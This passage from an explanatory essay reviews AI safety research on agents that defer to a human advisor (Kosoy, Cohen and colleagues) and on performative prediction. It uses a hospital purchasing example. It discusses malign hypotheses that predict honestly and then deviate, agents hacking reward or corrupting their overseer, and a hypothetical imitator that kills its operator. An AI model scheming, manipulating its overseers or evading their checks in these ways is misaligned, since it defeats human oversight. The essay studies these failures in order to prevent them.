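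Allowing for corrupt states requires further conditions. The advisor's actions must never lead from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one, and there must always be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. The agent's hypotheses must also agree on the reward in any state they agree is uncorrupt. The proof replaces the corrupt states with a single inescapable state where the reward is zero. Over n rounds, total regret grows no faster than n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) when the advisor is a soft maximizer, so the agent learns more slowly when less is assumed about the advisor.

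Kosoy's 2019 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced for a workshop on safe machine learning, gives an explicit algorithm for worlds with traps. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of equally likely hypotheses. Each one combines a model of the world with a model of the advisor.
2. At the start of each stretch of T rounds, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
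3. Before each planned action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor would never take that action under one or more of them, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs after each round and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff η.

The agent can take an action without having seen the advisor take it in the same situation. If Dana's choices on gloves rule out all the hypotheses under which she would refuse a particular syringe order, the agent can place that order itself. The guarantee therefore depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of situations.

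In the briefing example, this agent would leave X alone as long as the hypothesis that X is corrupting stayed on its list. Whether it stays depends on the cutoff η, which in the paper is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the horizon. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 rounds would have a cutoff of 10%, so it would drop the 5% hypothesis immediately and might switch the package on. With a horizon of 100 million rounds, the cutoff would be 1%, so the agent would keep the hypothesis and delegate.

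At that longer horizon, the agent would lose about 1% of the available value and delegate about 100 times, again ignoring constants. But the bound on regret includes a constant factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so with only 100 hypotheses the bound is 1,000 times larger. Even if all the other constants were 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% would then take a horizon of 10^20 rounds. The theorem is good evidence that the method can work in principle, but it doesn't show that a hospital could use it.

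The word "never" in the third step is also a problem. A realistic model of Dana would give almost every action some tiny probability, if only because she might click the wrong button, so the check would let almost everything through.

### Catastrophes the advisor cannot prevent

A merely sane advisor must not lose any long-term value, which is an odd requirement if a disaster is already on its way. Suppose somebody else is building a dangerous AI that has a small chance of escaping in each round. Each delay loses some expected value, so an advisor would count as sane only if she already responded in the best possible way, in which case she would hardly need the agent.

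In November 2017, Kosoy divided the uncorrupt states into safe and dangerous ones. The advisor must be sane in the safe states. In the dangerous states, following her may lead to catastrophe or corruption with a small probability δ per round. The agent's regret is usually on the order of δ × τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4), where τ is the expected number of rounds the best policy needs to end the danger.

In Kosoy's example, someone has to enter a secret code of n binary digits to prevent a catastrophe. In each round, they can add a 0, add a 1, or delete the last digit. Once all n digits are in place, trying to add another submits the code. The right code ends the danger for good, and a wrong one causes the catastrophe. The catastrophe can also happen by itself, with a probability of about 1/n^5 in each round.

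The advisor doesn't know the code, so she chooses among the three actions at random while the string is incomplete. But she can recognize the right code once the string is complete. If the string is wrong, she almost always deletes a digit, and if it is right, she submits it with probability ε.

If n = 30, the risk is about 1 in 24 million per round. Someone who knew the code could enter it in about 30 rounds, at a total risk of roughly 1 in 800,000. The advisor alone would need on the order of a billion (2^30) rounds, and the catastrophe would almost certainly happen first. The agent can instead enter a likely code, delegate to the advisor, and see whether she submits it or starts deleting it.

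In this example, the horizon grows as n^6, so the bound on the agent's regret is on the order of n^(−5) × n^(1/4) × n^(9/2) = n^(−1/4). The agent's risk of catastrophe therefore goes to zero as n grows, while the advisor's risk goes to one. Kosoy compares this to an agent that follows a person's approval, where the string is a plan the person can accept or reject.

The example shows that an agent can be much more capable than the advisor it depends on, but it strongly favors the agent, which starts with a fixed list of candidate codes while the advisor wanders among all 2^n of them. The bound also falls slowly, reaching 1% only when n is 100 million. The advisor's judgment of a finished code is always excellent because the example has no corrupt states. Kosoy says adding them is easy, but the agent would then need an advisor who avoids them.

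### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed these assumptions with Kosoy in 2019. Shah doubted that traps were the right focus. He thought an AI system was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about a system that would cause one on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. An agent hacks its own reward channel on purpose, but only because its model of corruption is wrong. Something similar applies to a malign hypothesis, a hypothesis in the agent's prior that is itself a scheming agent. It might predict correctly for years, then make a false prediction at a crucial moment to cause a disaster. At that moment its predictions would differ from those of the other hypotheses, so the agent would delegate to the advisor, whose choice would count as evidence against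 the malign hypothesis.

This works only if a better hypothesis is still on the list. Shah thought finding the right set of hypotheses was probably the main difficulty. If none of the purchasing system's hypotheses allows for briefings that corrupt Dana, ten days without X look like a matter of taste. The system might then use X as soon as X offered a small saving.

Kosoy answered that the agent should have something like a universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favors simpler ones, or whatever practical substitute general intelligence requires. Shah thought this was probably wrong. He expected many more hypotheses to support capable behavior than to support behavior that was also safe, and he doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior. Kosoy replied that it didn't matter whether the prior was explicit. A system powerful enough to be dangerous would need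 sophisticated models of people anyway, so modeling the advisor shouldn't make the task much harder.

A powerful system could therefore plausibly represent the true form of corruption, but it might not give that hypothesis enough weight early enough for it to survive the cutoff. A realistic agent can't assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, treats this closely related problem as unsolved. The problem is especially bad when the environment contains other agents, since an agent can't fully simulate another agent that is simulating it. The same difficulty arises with Dana, because she changes her behavior as she learns how the system works.

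Kosoy raised gradual corruption as a guess at what was bothering Shah. In the real world, an advisor avoids most corruption, but not all of it and not every time. She agreed that the model was extremely simplified and pointed to her treatment of partial corruption as progress. She also suggested a softer design in which the agent's policy has to stay close to the advisor's. If the advisor's normal behavior leads to corruption only slowly, the agent's should too.

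Her proposed measure of closeness resembles the infinity-Rényi divergence, which caps how much more likely one policy can make any outcome than another. If the cap is a factor of ten, a 1 in 10,000 chance of corruption under Dana's policy can rise to at most 1 in 1,000 under the system's. However, *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows that a constraint based on KL divergence, which averages over outcomes instead of capping each one, stops being reliable for an advanced agent when the trusted policy is a Bayesian model of a person's policy. A cap on every outcome is stricter, but it would still be relative to a learned model of Dana, which may give too much probability to things she would never do.

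Shah's most concrete objection was about plans that the advisor doesn't understand. Suppose an AI agent rewarded for making paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that the advisor wouldn't build something strange and complicated without understanding it, so the agent couldn't either. She added that the advisor could keep a diary of her reasoning, which the agent would also have to maintain.

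The reply is convincing for nanorobots, since most people would hesitate to switch on a mysterious machine. It is less convincing for dangers that look ordinary; Dana would have no reason to hesitate over a free software package from a supplier, for example.

Shah also asked whether the method was any safer than having a human review every action, or just a way to do the same thing with fewer questions. Kosoy said the current version was more or less the latter, although the imagined reviewer should be quite conservative.

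Another commenter raised a problem with handing over control partway through a plan. A person who acts sensibly when left alone may not do so after an AI system has half-built a nuclear reactor that she doesn't understand. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real, because the advisor can't see the reasoning behind what the system has already done. Dana might face it when the system refers a decision to her about the last of forty contracts that it has been renegotiating together. The theorems require the advisor to choose safely in every uncorrupt state, including states that she would never have reached on her own.

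### Later proposals

Kosoy later proposed the "Hippocratic principle", which says that an AI system shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone. A system could satisfy this by always delegating to the user, but Kosoy outlined a protocol that tries to do better. The user regularly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail, and how soon. For a short period, the system chooses among actions the user might plausibly have taken, favoring those after which the user would report better prospects. It then repeats the process from the user's new report.

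If the advisor's own behavior would lead to her corruption with probability ε over some period, a system that picks at random from the best fraction φ of what she might do has at most an ε/φ chance of corrupting her over that period. With ε = 0.1% per week and φ = 20%, the limit is 0.5% per week. In the worst case, this would add up to about 23% over a year, so long projects would need a much lower ε or a larger φ.

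The periods have to be short because the tasks are hard. Suppose Dana, working alone on a very difficult project, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a 1 in 100 chance of becoming corrupted and falsely reporting success. A system that selected for reports of success at the end of the project would get a false report ten times out of eleven. Over one week, corruption is much less likely, and a better report is more likely to reflect real progress. Kosoy later noted that this version of the protocol was not entirely right and replaced it.

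*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still lists traps as an open problem. It isn't clear how to define successful learning when they exist, and finding the best plan is NP-hard even with a small number of simple hypotheses. One direction it describes, called Expanding Safety Envelope, starts from a set of actions the designers already know to be safe. Trying these may reveal more safe actions, which may reveal still more. For the hospital, the starting set could be orders it has placed for years without trouble. People then supply much of their knowledge at the start, before the system can influence them. However, an agent with a rich prior can identify new safe actions only approximately.

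Kosoy's main hope for alignment has since moved to Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), a hypothetical protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she argues that PSI or something similar could make a full superintelligence easier to align than a deliberately restricted system. She was still recruiting researchers to mentor in January 2026, but her recent technical posts are about other parts of learning theory, such as learners that may give several answers at once.

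In later work on asking for help, Plaut and colleagues avoid the need for an explicit list of hypotheses by assuming that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Shah's objection in its original form no longer applies, but the agent now depends on a good measure of similarity. If the slanted briefings look just like the honest ones, the agent has no reason to ask for help.

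## Imitation that asks the human when it is unsure

Cohen and colleagues built an imitator that asks its demonstrator when it is unsure. Unlike Kosoy's agents, it doesn't try to outperform her, so it never has to work out which orders are good.

Earlier guarantees for imitation covered only worlds that restart, such as one where a driver gets a new car after every crash. This imitator works in a world that never restarts. That matters for corruption because nobody can reset Dana after she has been misled.

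### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of models of Dana. Each model is a policy with a prior weight, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever Dana makes a choice. It doesn't update them when it places an order itself, since that order isn't evidence about her.

Next, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps only the first two, because 0.08 is less than 0.1 × 0.98. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious but also makes it ask more questions.

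The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator asks Dana with the leftover probability, and she chooses the action herself.

Suppose the hospital can buy syringes from supplier A or supplier B, and the imitator has kept three models. The models assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to Dana choosing A, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to Dana choosing B. The imitator orders from A with probability 0.3 and from B with probability 0.5, so it acts alone with probability 0.8 and asks Dana with probability 0.2.

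If the second model is correct, the hospital buys from A with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38, compared with 0.4 if Dana made every choice. If the three models start with equal weights and Dana chooses A when asked, their new weights are about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

Using the minimum ensures that, as long as the correct model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than Dana would. A bad model can still make it ask unnecessary questions. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) therefore presented the method as a defense against the malign hypotheses that Kosoy had discussed with Shah. When one of these hypotheses finally makes its false prediction, it disagrees with the correct model, which makes the imitator more likely to ask.

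Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She decides which of four features, such as a Michelin star, each restaurant should have, and the imitator has about half a million models of her habits. A client quits once the recommendations look clearly different from what the client wants. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked her an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so she had to make only about 4% of the recommendations herself.

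### The two main theorems

The first theorem limits the number of questions. Let θₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the correct model of the demonstrator. Then the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities, over an infinite future, satisfies

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the query probability θₜ has to shrink toward zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely many questions. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

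The second theorem is about unlikely events. Let B be any event that depends only on the actions and observations in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator chooses every action. Let E be the event that the correct model is always among those the imitator keeps. If the imitator is in charge instead, then

P(B and E) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)))]³.

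The right-hand side approaches zero as p does. An event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is therefore also unlikely under the imitator, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing about her.

The theorem covers B only when E also happens. E has a probability of at least 1 − α/w, according to a separate result, so the total probability of B could exceed the bound by up to α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, the excess could be as much as 1 percentage point, even for events the demonstrator would never cause.

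Both theorems are numerically very weak. Suppose there are two actions, w is 1% and α is 0.01%. Then s is about 5 × 10^15, and over 1,000 orders, the bound on B falls below 1 only if Dana's own probability of causing B is less than about e^(−17,000,000). In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10^50, although the imitator asked only a few hundred questions. The theorems show that this kind of safety is possible in a world without restarts, but a hospital couldn't use them to calculate its risk.

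An intermediate step in the proof gives more useful numbers. As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, the probability of any action, whether the imitator chooses it or asks and the demonstrator chooses it, is at most (1 + θₜ) times what it would be under the demonstrator. If the query probability θₜ never exceeded 1%, the probability of a disaster during the next 100 orders would be at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times what it would be under Dana. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would become at most 2.7 in 10,000. The final theorem is much weaker because the limit on queries holds only on average, and a rare disaster might come with an unusually long period of querying.

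Paul Christiano asked whether the imitator's risk of catastrophe could be limited to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, for a small ε that the designer chooses. Cohen thought so but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that his existing bound was loose because of the proof technique and not the algorithm.

### Choosing α and paying for caution

The designer has to set α well below w, but w is the prior weight of a model nobody can identify in advance. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w.

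Koen Holtman, a commenter on Cohen's post, showed what happens if α is too high. Suppose the imitator has 10 billion equally likely models of its operator. One is correct, and the others make the same predictions until a certain moment, when they all predict an action that would kill the operator. With α = 1/10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, so the correct one is almost certainly missing. The models it keeps all agree, so the imitator kills the operator without asking. With α = 10^(−11), it keeps every model, so it detects the disagreement and can't take the fatal action by itself.

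The theorems are consistent with this. In the first case, α/w is a million, so there is no guarantee that the imitator keeps the correct model. In the second, α/w is 0.1, so the imitator keeps the correct model with a probability of at least 90%.

Holtman also considered what happens after the murder. The imitator soon starts asking questions again, but a dead operator can only answer with inaction. The imitator drops every model that predicts anything else and ends up doing nothing, which is now an accurate imitation of the operator. Corruption could have a similar effect. If all the retained models wrongly agreed that Dana would switch on the slanted briefings, the imitator would switch them on, put its later questions to a misled Dana, and treat her answers as correct.

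A very low α avoids this but can require a great many questions. Christiano pointed out that if each of N wrong models makes its one false prediction at a different moment, the imitator may need about N questions to rule them all out. The number of questions would then be roughly proportional to 1/w, and he guessed that w could be less than 2^(−10^14) for a realistic model of a person.

Cohen replied that a few early observations would eliminate most of the wrong models. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong choice, a single answer from Dana nearly doubles the correct model's weight, and 20 such answers would multiply a very small weight by about a million. The paper suggests starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, which would have this effect, and five years of Dana's orders might do the same.

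Cohen and Christiano then disagreed about the malign models that would survive this period because they predict Dana perfectly until they deviate. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be simpler, and so have more prior weight, because a malign one has to predict her correctly and also determine when to deviate. Christiano thought the malign model could be shorter because it might derive a compressed description of a person by itself. If it were 100 bits shorter, there could be around 2^100 malign models simpler than the honest one. Neither had a proof, and how demanding the method is depends heavily on which of them is right.

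### Traps the advisor almost never enters

In the discussion of his post, Cohen asked Kosoy about a trap that the advisor falls into with a probability of one in a billion. He asked whether there was any limit on the probability that the agent in her 2019 paper would fall into it, and Kosoy confirmed that there wasn't. Her agent checks only for actions that the advisor would never take, so it might deliberately enter a trap that the advisor has even a tiny chance of entering.

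Cohen's imitator handles this case better. As long as it keeps the correct model, the probability that it takes such an action by itself is at most one in a billion. It needs no information about whether the trap exists or how often the demonstrator would enter it.

Kosoy replied that her result could easily be extended to an advisor who sometimes takes unsafe actions, provided the advisor takes them much less often than the best action. Her soft-maximizer model already allows some unsafe actions. The advisor's probability of taking one is at most about e^(−β) per round, and the agent's is at most about t^(2/3)/β over the whole horizon. If t and β are both a million, the agent's limit is 1%, far higher than the advisor's limit of e^(−1,000,000) per round.

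She attributed the difference to the two agents' aims. Her agent aims for nearly the best possible performance, which is better than the advisor's, so it sometimes has to do things the advisor rarely does. The imitator only has to match the advisor. In the hospital, the imitator would therefore be safer around rare traps but would also copy Dana's ordinary mistakes.

### What the guarantee covers when the advisor can be corrupted

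The theorem on unlikely events compares what happens under the imitator with what would happen if the demonstrator took every action. To apply it to corruption, let B be a sequence of events that would corrupt Dana, such as a month of false market reports sent to her from the purchasing department's account. If Dana ran the department alone, she would almost certainly never send herself false reports. The imitator is therefore unlikely to send them either, at least in the theorem's qualitative sense.

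The guarantee is much less helpful if Dana might have corrupted herself. Suppose that, working alone, she would have a 30% chance of switching on the slanted briefings within a year. An imitator that switches them on 30% of the time is copying her perfectly. Unlike Kosoy's theorems, this guarantee doesn't require an advisor who avoids corruption, but it also offers no protection if she fails to avoid it.

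The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator and the rest of the world are "fair", meaning that they respond to actions in the same way whoever chose them. Drift caused by lack of practice breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply. Dana stays in practice in the comparison world, where she places every order, but she may gradually lose her feel for prices in the real one, where the imitator places most of them. This could happen even if the orders were identical in both worlds, because the change comes from Dana not placing them herself.

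Neither the limit on queries nor a further theorem depends on fairness. The theorem shows that the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's policy if the correct model stays among those it keeps. But that policy is the one Dana actually follows, including any changes over time. If she becomes careless and the imitator has a model that predicts this, it will accurately imitate a careless Dana. It will also ask her less and less often, which could make her more careless still. Later versions trained on the orders she gives after this change could continue the decline.

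In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy noted that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. She also said a malign hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of running it, without making a false prediction. The best solution she knew was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that the point was worth noting.

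More ordinary influences can also bypass the modeled history, which contains only the actions, the observations and who chose each action. Suppose a supplier learns that the hospital now uses an AI system and starts inviting Dana to expensive dinners, because her occasional decisions have become more valuable. The imitator's records don't include the dinners. If the dinners would have happened anyway, a model could treat their effect on her choices as random variation. But if they happen because the imitator is in use, a comparison with Dana choosing the orders herself, given the same order history, misses their effect.

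The last major assumption is that one of the imitator's models matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit this is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model will never match a person perfectly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the closest available model rarely causes it, but they do not prove it.

In theory, the list of models could include every program that runs in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. Cohen also points out that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which avoids some of the problems an agent usually has when it models a world that contains it. But a practical system would probably use something like a group of neural networks, and Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, worried that these might all make the same mistake. If every network modeled Dana as a skeptical reader of each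 briefing, their predictions would agree even after she had stopped reading skeptically, and the system wouldn't ask. Cohen accepted this and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

### A pessimistic agent that seeks reward

Taking the minimum over plausible models comes from an earlier agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. Their pessimistic agent seeks reward instead of copying someone. It keeps a set of plausible world models, judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and can defer to a mentor, who may be human.

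Suppose the purchasing system has three such models. They predict that switching on the free briefing software would be worth 9, 8 and 1, and that leaving it off would be worth 6, 6 and 5. If the models are equally likely, a system that maximizes the average switches the software on, because the average is 6 with it and 5.67 without it. A pessimistic system leaves it off, because the worst case is 1 with the software and 5 without it.

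This agent could do better than its mentor, which the imitator isn't designed to do. But its objective still depends on consequences, so it may have an influence incentive. Pessimism blocks a plan to mislead Dana only if at least one plausible model predicts a bad outcome. If misleading her earned a high reward in every plausible model, even the worst case would look good. Cohen noted that he and Hutter had not proved finite error bounds for the pessimistic agent like those for the imitator.

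### Can an imitator keep learning?

Even a perfect imitation of Dana as she is today would go out of date, since she learns about new drugs and suppliers every month. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation learning can copy a person as she is at one moment but not the way she works things out over weeks and months. Designers would then want to add another learning method, and the safety argument for imitation would no longer cover the resulting system.

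His example is a system that learns to play Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If the designers then let it keep learning by maximizing its score, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Similarly, an imitator of Dana that kept learning by reducing costs could develop a reason to influence her, even if it had none at first.

Byrnes was responding to a plan by Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher. In this plan, a person takes carefully restricted advice from a slightly smarter AI system. An imitator then learns to act as the advised person would and takes the person's place in the next round. The plan relies on the view that imitators are probably safe, which Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*.

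Wyeth replied that he didn't want to add a second objective. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn in the same way. Training would still reward only accurate imitation, but the system would also imitate how the person changes with experience. It might even update its own weights while running, using an update rule it had learned by imitation.

Byrnes thought this was unrealistic and offered a test involving AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose a neural network is trained on records of AlphaZero improving from a beginner to a grandmaster with a rating of 2,500. Could the network, with its weights fixed, then keep improving to a superhuman 3,500? Wyeth agreed that it couldn't, but he thought a future imitation learner could if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did.

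In his replies to comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes gave another example, as a thought experiment that nobody had run. A language model whose training data contains no linear algebra is given several textbooks on the subject as input. He predicts that it couldn't build on the ideas in the books, because its weights stay fixed and it has to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts afresh for every word it writes. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense a month later. One commenter answered that a model could write explanations for itself and use them in later steps. Byrnes replied that the model would find these notes just as hard to understand as the textbooks.

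Cohen and colleagues' mathematics supports Wyeth in principle. Their demonstrator's policy can depend on the entire history, including everything she learns from recorded events, so the theorems cover an imitator that learns with her. However, the theorems require a model that captures her learning correctly, and Byrnes doubts that any practical imitation learner could find one. If he is right, designers will have to choose between an imitator that falls behind her and one that keeps learning without the theorems' guarantee. Wyeth has since come to doubt that his plan would work, because it is hard to limit how much computation a language model used as an advisor has already absorbed in training.

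Even if Wyeth's kind of imitator is possible, it would have the person's weaknesses as a learner. If a month of slanted briefings would have changed Dana's mind, the same briefings should change the answers of a faithful imitation of her. The supplier would then have two targets, and the hospital couldn't rely on one to detect that the other had been misled.

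## Imitators that change the people they imitate

An imitator can also change its demonstrator without help from a supplier. If Dana reads its drafts every day, she may pick up some of its habits. The next version learns those habits from her new orders, and she then reads that version's drafts.

The change can come from drift alone, because no step in this loop needs a plan or a goal. The imitator predicts Dana, Dana does her job, and the engineers keep the system up to date.

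### How a small error adds up

Suppose the same system serves purchasing managers at several hundred hospitals. At first they give half of their doubtful orders to the cheaper supplier, so the strength of this habit is h = 0.50. Every version of the system copies the habit with a constant error of +0.01. Between versions, the managers' habit moves 20% of the way toward the system's.

The first version picks the cheaper supplier 51% of the time. This moves the managers' own rate, h, up by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, to 0.502. The second version imitates them with a rate of 0.512, and h rises to 0.504. After 50 rounds h is 0.60, although no version differed by more than 0.01 from the managers it imitated.

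An engineer who tests each version on the latest orders finds an equally small error every time. The engineer would see that the orders had changed only by comparing them with the first year's, and might reasonably attribute the change to prices.

The error has to be in the same direction each round. If it were randomly +0.01 or −0.01, most of the steps would cancel out, and the typical shift after 50 rounds would be about 0.014.

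Professional training or hospital rules, for example, may also pull the managers back toward their old habit. If they return by 5% of their distance from the start in each round, the shift stops growing at 0.04, where the return cancels the 0.002 added each round. They cover most of that distance in the first 50 rounds. A weak pull is therefore enough to stop the drift, but the managers still end up four times as far from their starting point as any test of the system would suggest.

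The records can drift even if the managers' own habit stays at 0.50. If they approve 77% of the system's drafts unchanged, each version learns mostly from the previous version's output, and the system's error grows from 0.01 to 0.01/0.23, or about 0.043.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, and an AI model turned those views into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants left 77% of the paragraphs unedited, and most of their edits to the rest were minor. The 77% shows how much AI text goes out under a person's name, but it is little guide to how much of that text is wrong, because many of the unedited paragraphs may already have been accurate.

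### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In this theory, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of behavior that results from using that model. Retraining follows the rule

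θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is stable if retraining it on the behavior it causes gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers:

- ε measures how strongly people respond. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of behavior moves by at most ε.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
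- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. When a model forecasts a single number and the loss is the squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If raising the forecast by ten boxes of gloves makes Dana order fewer than ten extra boxes, retraining converges. If it makes her order five extra, each round at least halves the distance.

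Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each new version predicts the opposite of the last. Dana might behave like this if she took a forecast of "will order masks" as a sign that somebody had already ordered them.

A stable point is not necessarily a good one. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, suppose that Dana would pick her usual supplier with probability 0.7 if there were no forecast, but a forecast q changes this to 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5). A first forecast of 0.7 raises her probability to 0.74. Repeated retraining raises it to 0.748, then 0.7496, and it settles at 0.75. The forecast is now exactly right, but it has raised Dana's probability by five percentage points, and nothing in the mathematics makes 0.75 better for her than 0.7.

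The stable forecast doesn't have the lowest possible error. A forecast of 0.833 would raise Dana's probability to 0.767. That forecast would be almost seven percentage points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because Dana's choices would be easier to predict.

Retraining doesn't search for this forecast, because each round of training doesn't account for the effects of the model's own outputs. But the hospital could find it by accident. If it tries several versions and keeps the one with the lowest error in use, it favors versions that make Dana more predictable. The change in Dana is then manipulation instead of drift, even if the engineers trained every version only to imitate her.

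Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, for losses that meet certain conditions, the stable model is close to the model with the lowest error in use when people respond weakly. When people respond more strongly, the two models can be very different. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, so retraining still converges, but to the model with the highest error in use.

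*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining converges better when it uses earlier datasets as well as the newest one. In the drift example, always taking a quarter of the training data from the first year would stop the shift at 0.04, even if nothing pulled the managers back. But the old orders would also slow the system's response when managers changed their habits for good reasons, such as a safer drug.

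The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same behavior in the people who use it, whenever they use it. The drift example breaks this assumption, because the managers' habit depends on every version they have worked with so far. Unless something pulls them back, retraining has no stable point to reach.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Sometimes any of several different predictions would turn out to be accurate if people acted on it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with a bank run.

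Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn the bank run into a calculation. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which is true at 10%, 60% and 90%. We can't use accuracy to choose between these three forecasts, even though the difference matters greatly to the bank's customers.

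With retraining, the outcome depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 50% leads to an actual probability of 47.6%, and further rounds lower it toward 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%, and further rounds raise it toward 90%. The forecast of 60% is accurate, but any small error sends later forecasts away from it.

A system that took its own influence into account would favor forecasts that made the world more certain, whether that meant a safe bank or a ruined one. Under a common scoring rule, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for an accurate forecast of 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the forecast with the highest expected score is usually inaccurate. In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, people at a company worry that its all-purpose prediction machine will learn to make self-fulfilling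 prophecies.

An imitator that writes drafts is in a similar position. Suppose two suppliers sell equally good catheters, and Dana approves 95% of drafts whichever supplier they name. An imitator that always names the same supplier will then be 95% accurate, no matter which one it is. A few early orders may decide which supplier the system learns to name. Three years later, the other supplier may have closed its local warehouse, which would make Dana's habit of ordering from the named supplier look like good judgment.

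### One system and many people

A system that learns from many people can also give them too much confidence in a shared mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who all estimate the same quantity, such as how often a supplier delivers late. The system combines their estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence again in every round.

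Suppose there are n people, the system gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's report a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own estimate. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never converges to the truth if n × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1. The confidence that comes from double counting then grows exponentially, while new observations arrive at a steady rate and soon have almost no effect.

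With 100 managers, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. If Dana were the only user, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1, so either she or the system would have to give the other's estimate more weight than their own. This kind of error is therefore a greater danger for a widely used system than for one that learns from a single advisor. The model leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the system gets from elsewhere, and people may trust a report less when it draws on a larger group.

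Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model discussed four questions from a Reddit debating forum with an "authority" that summarized the group's own views. On all four, the group ended up near one extreme. This result makes the mechanism more plausible, but language models told to trust an authority may be much easier to sway than people.

### Do people really move toward the system?

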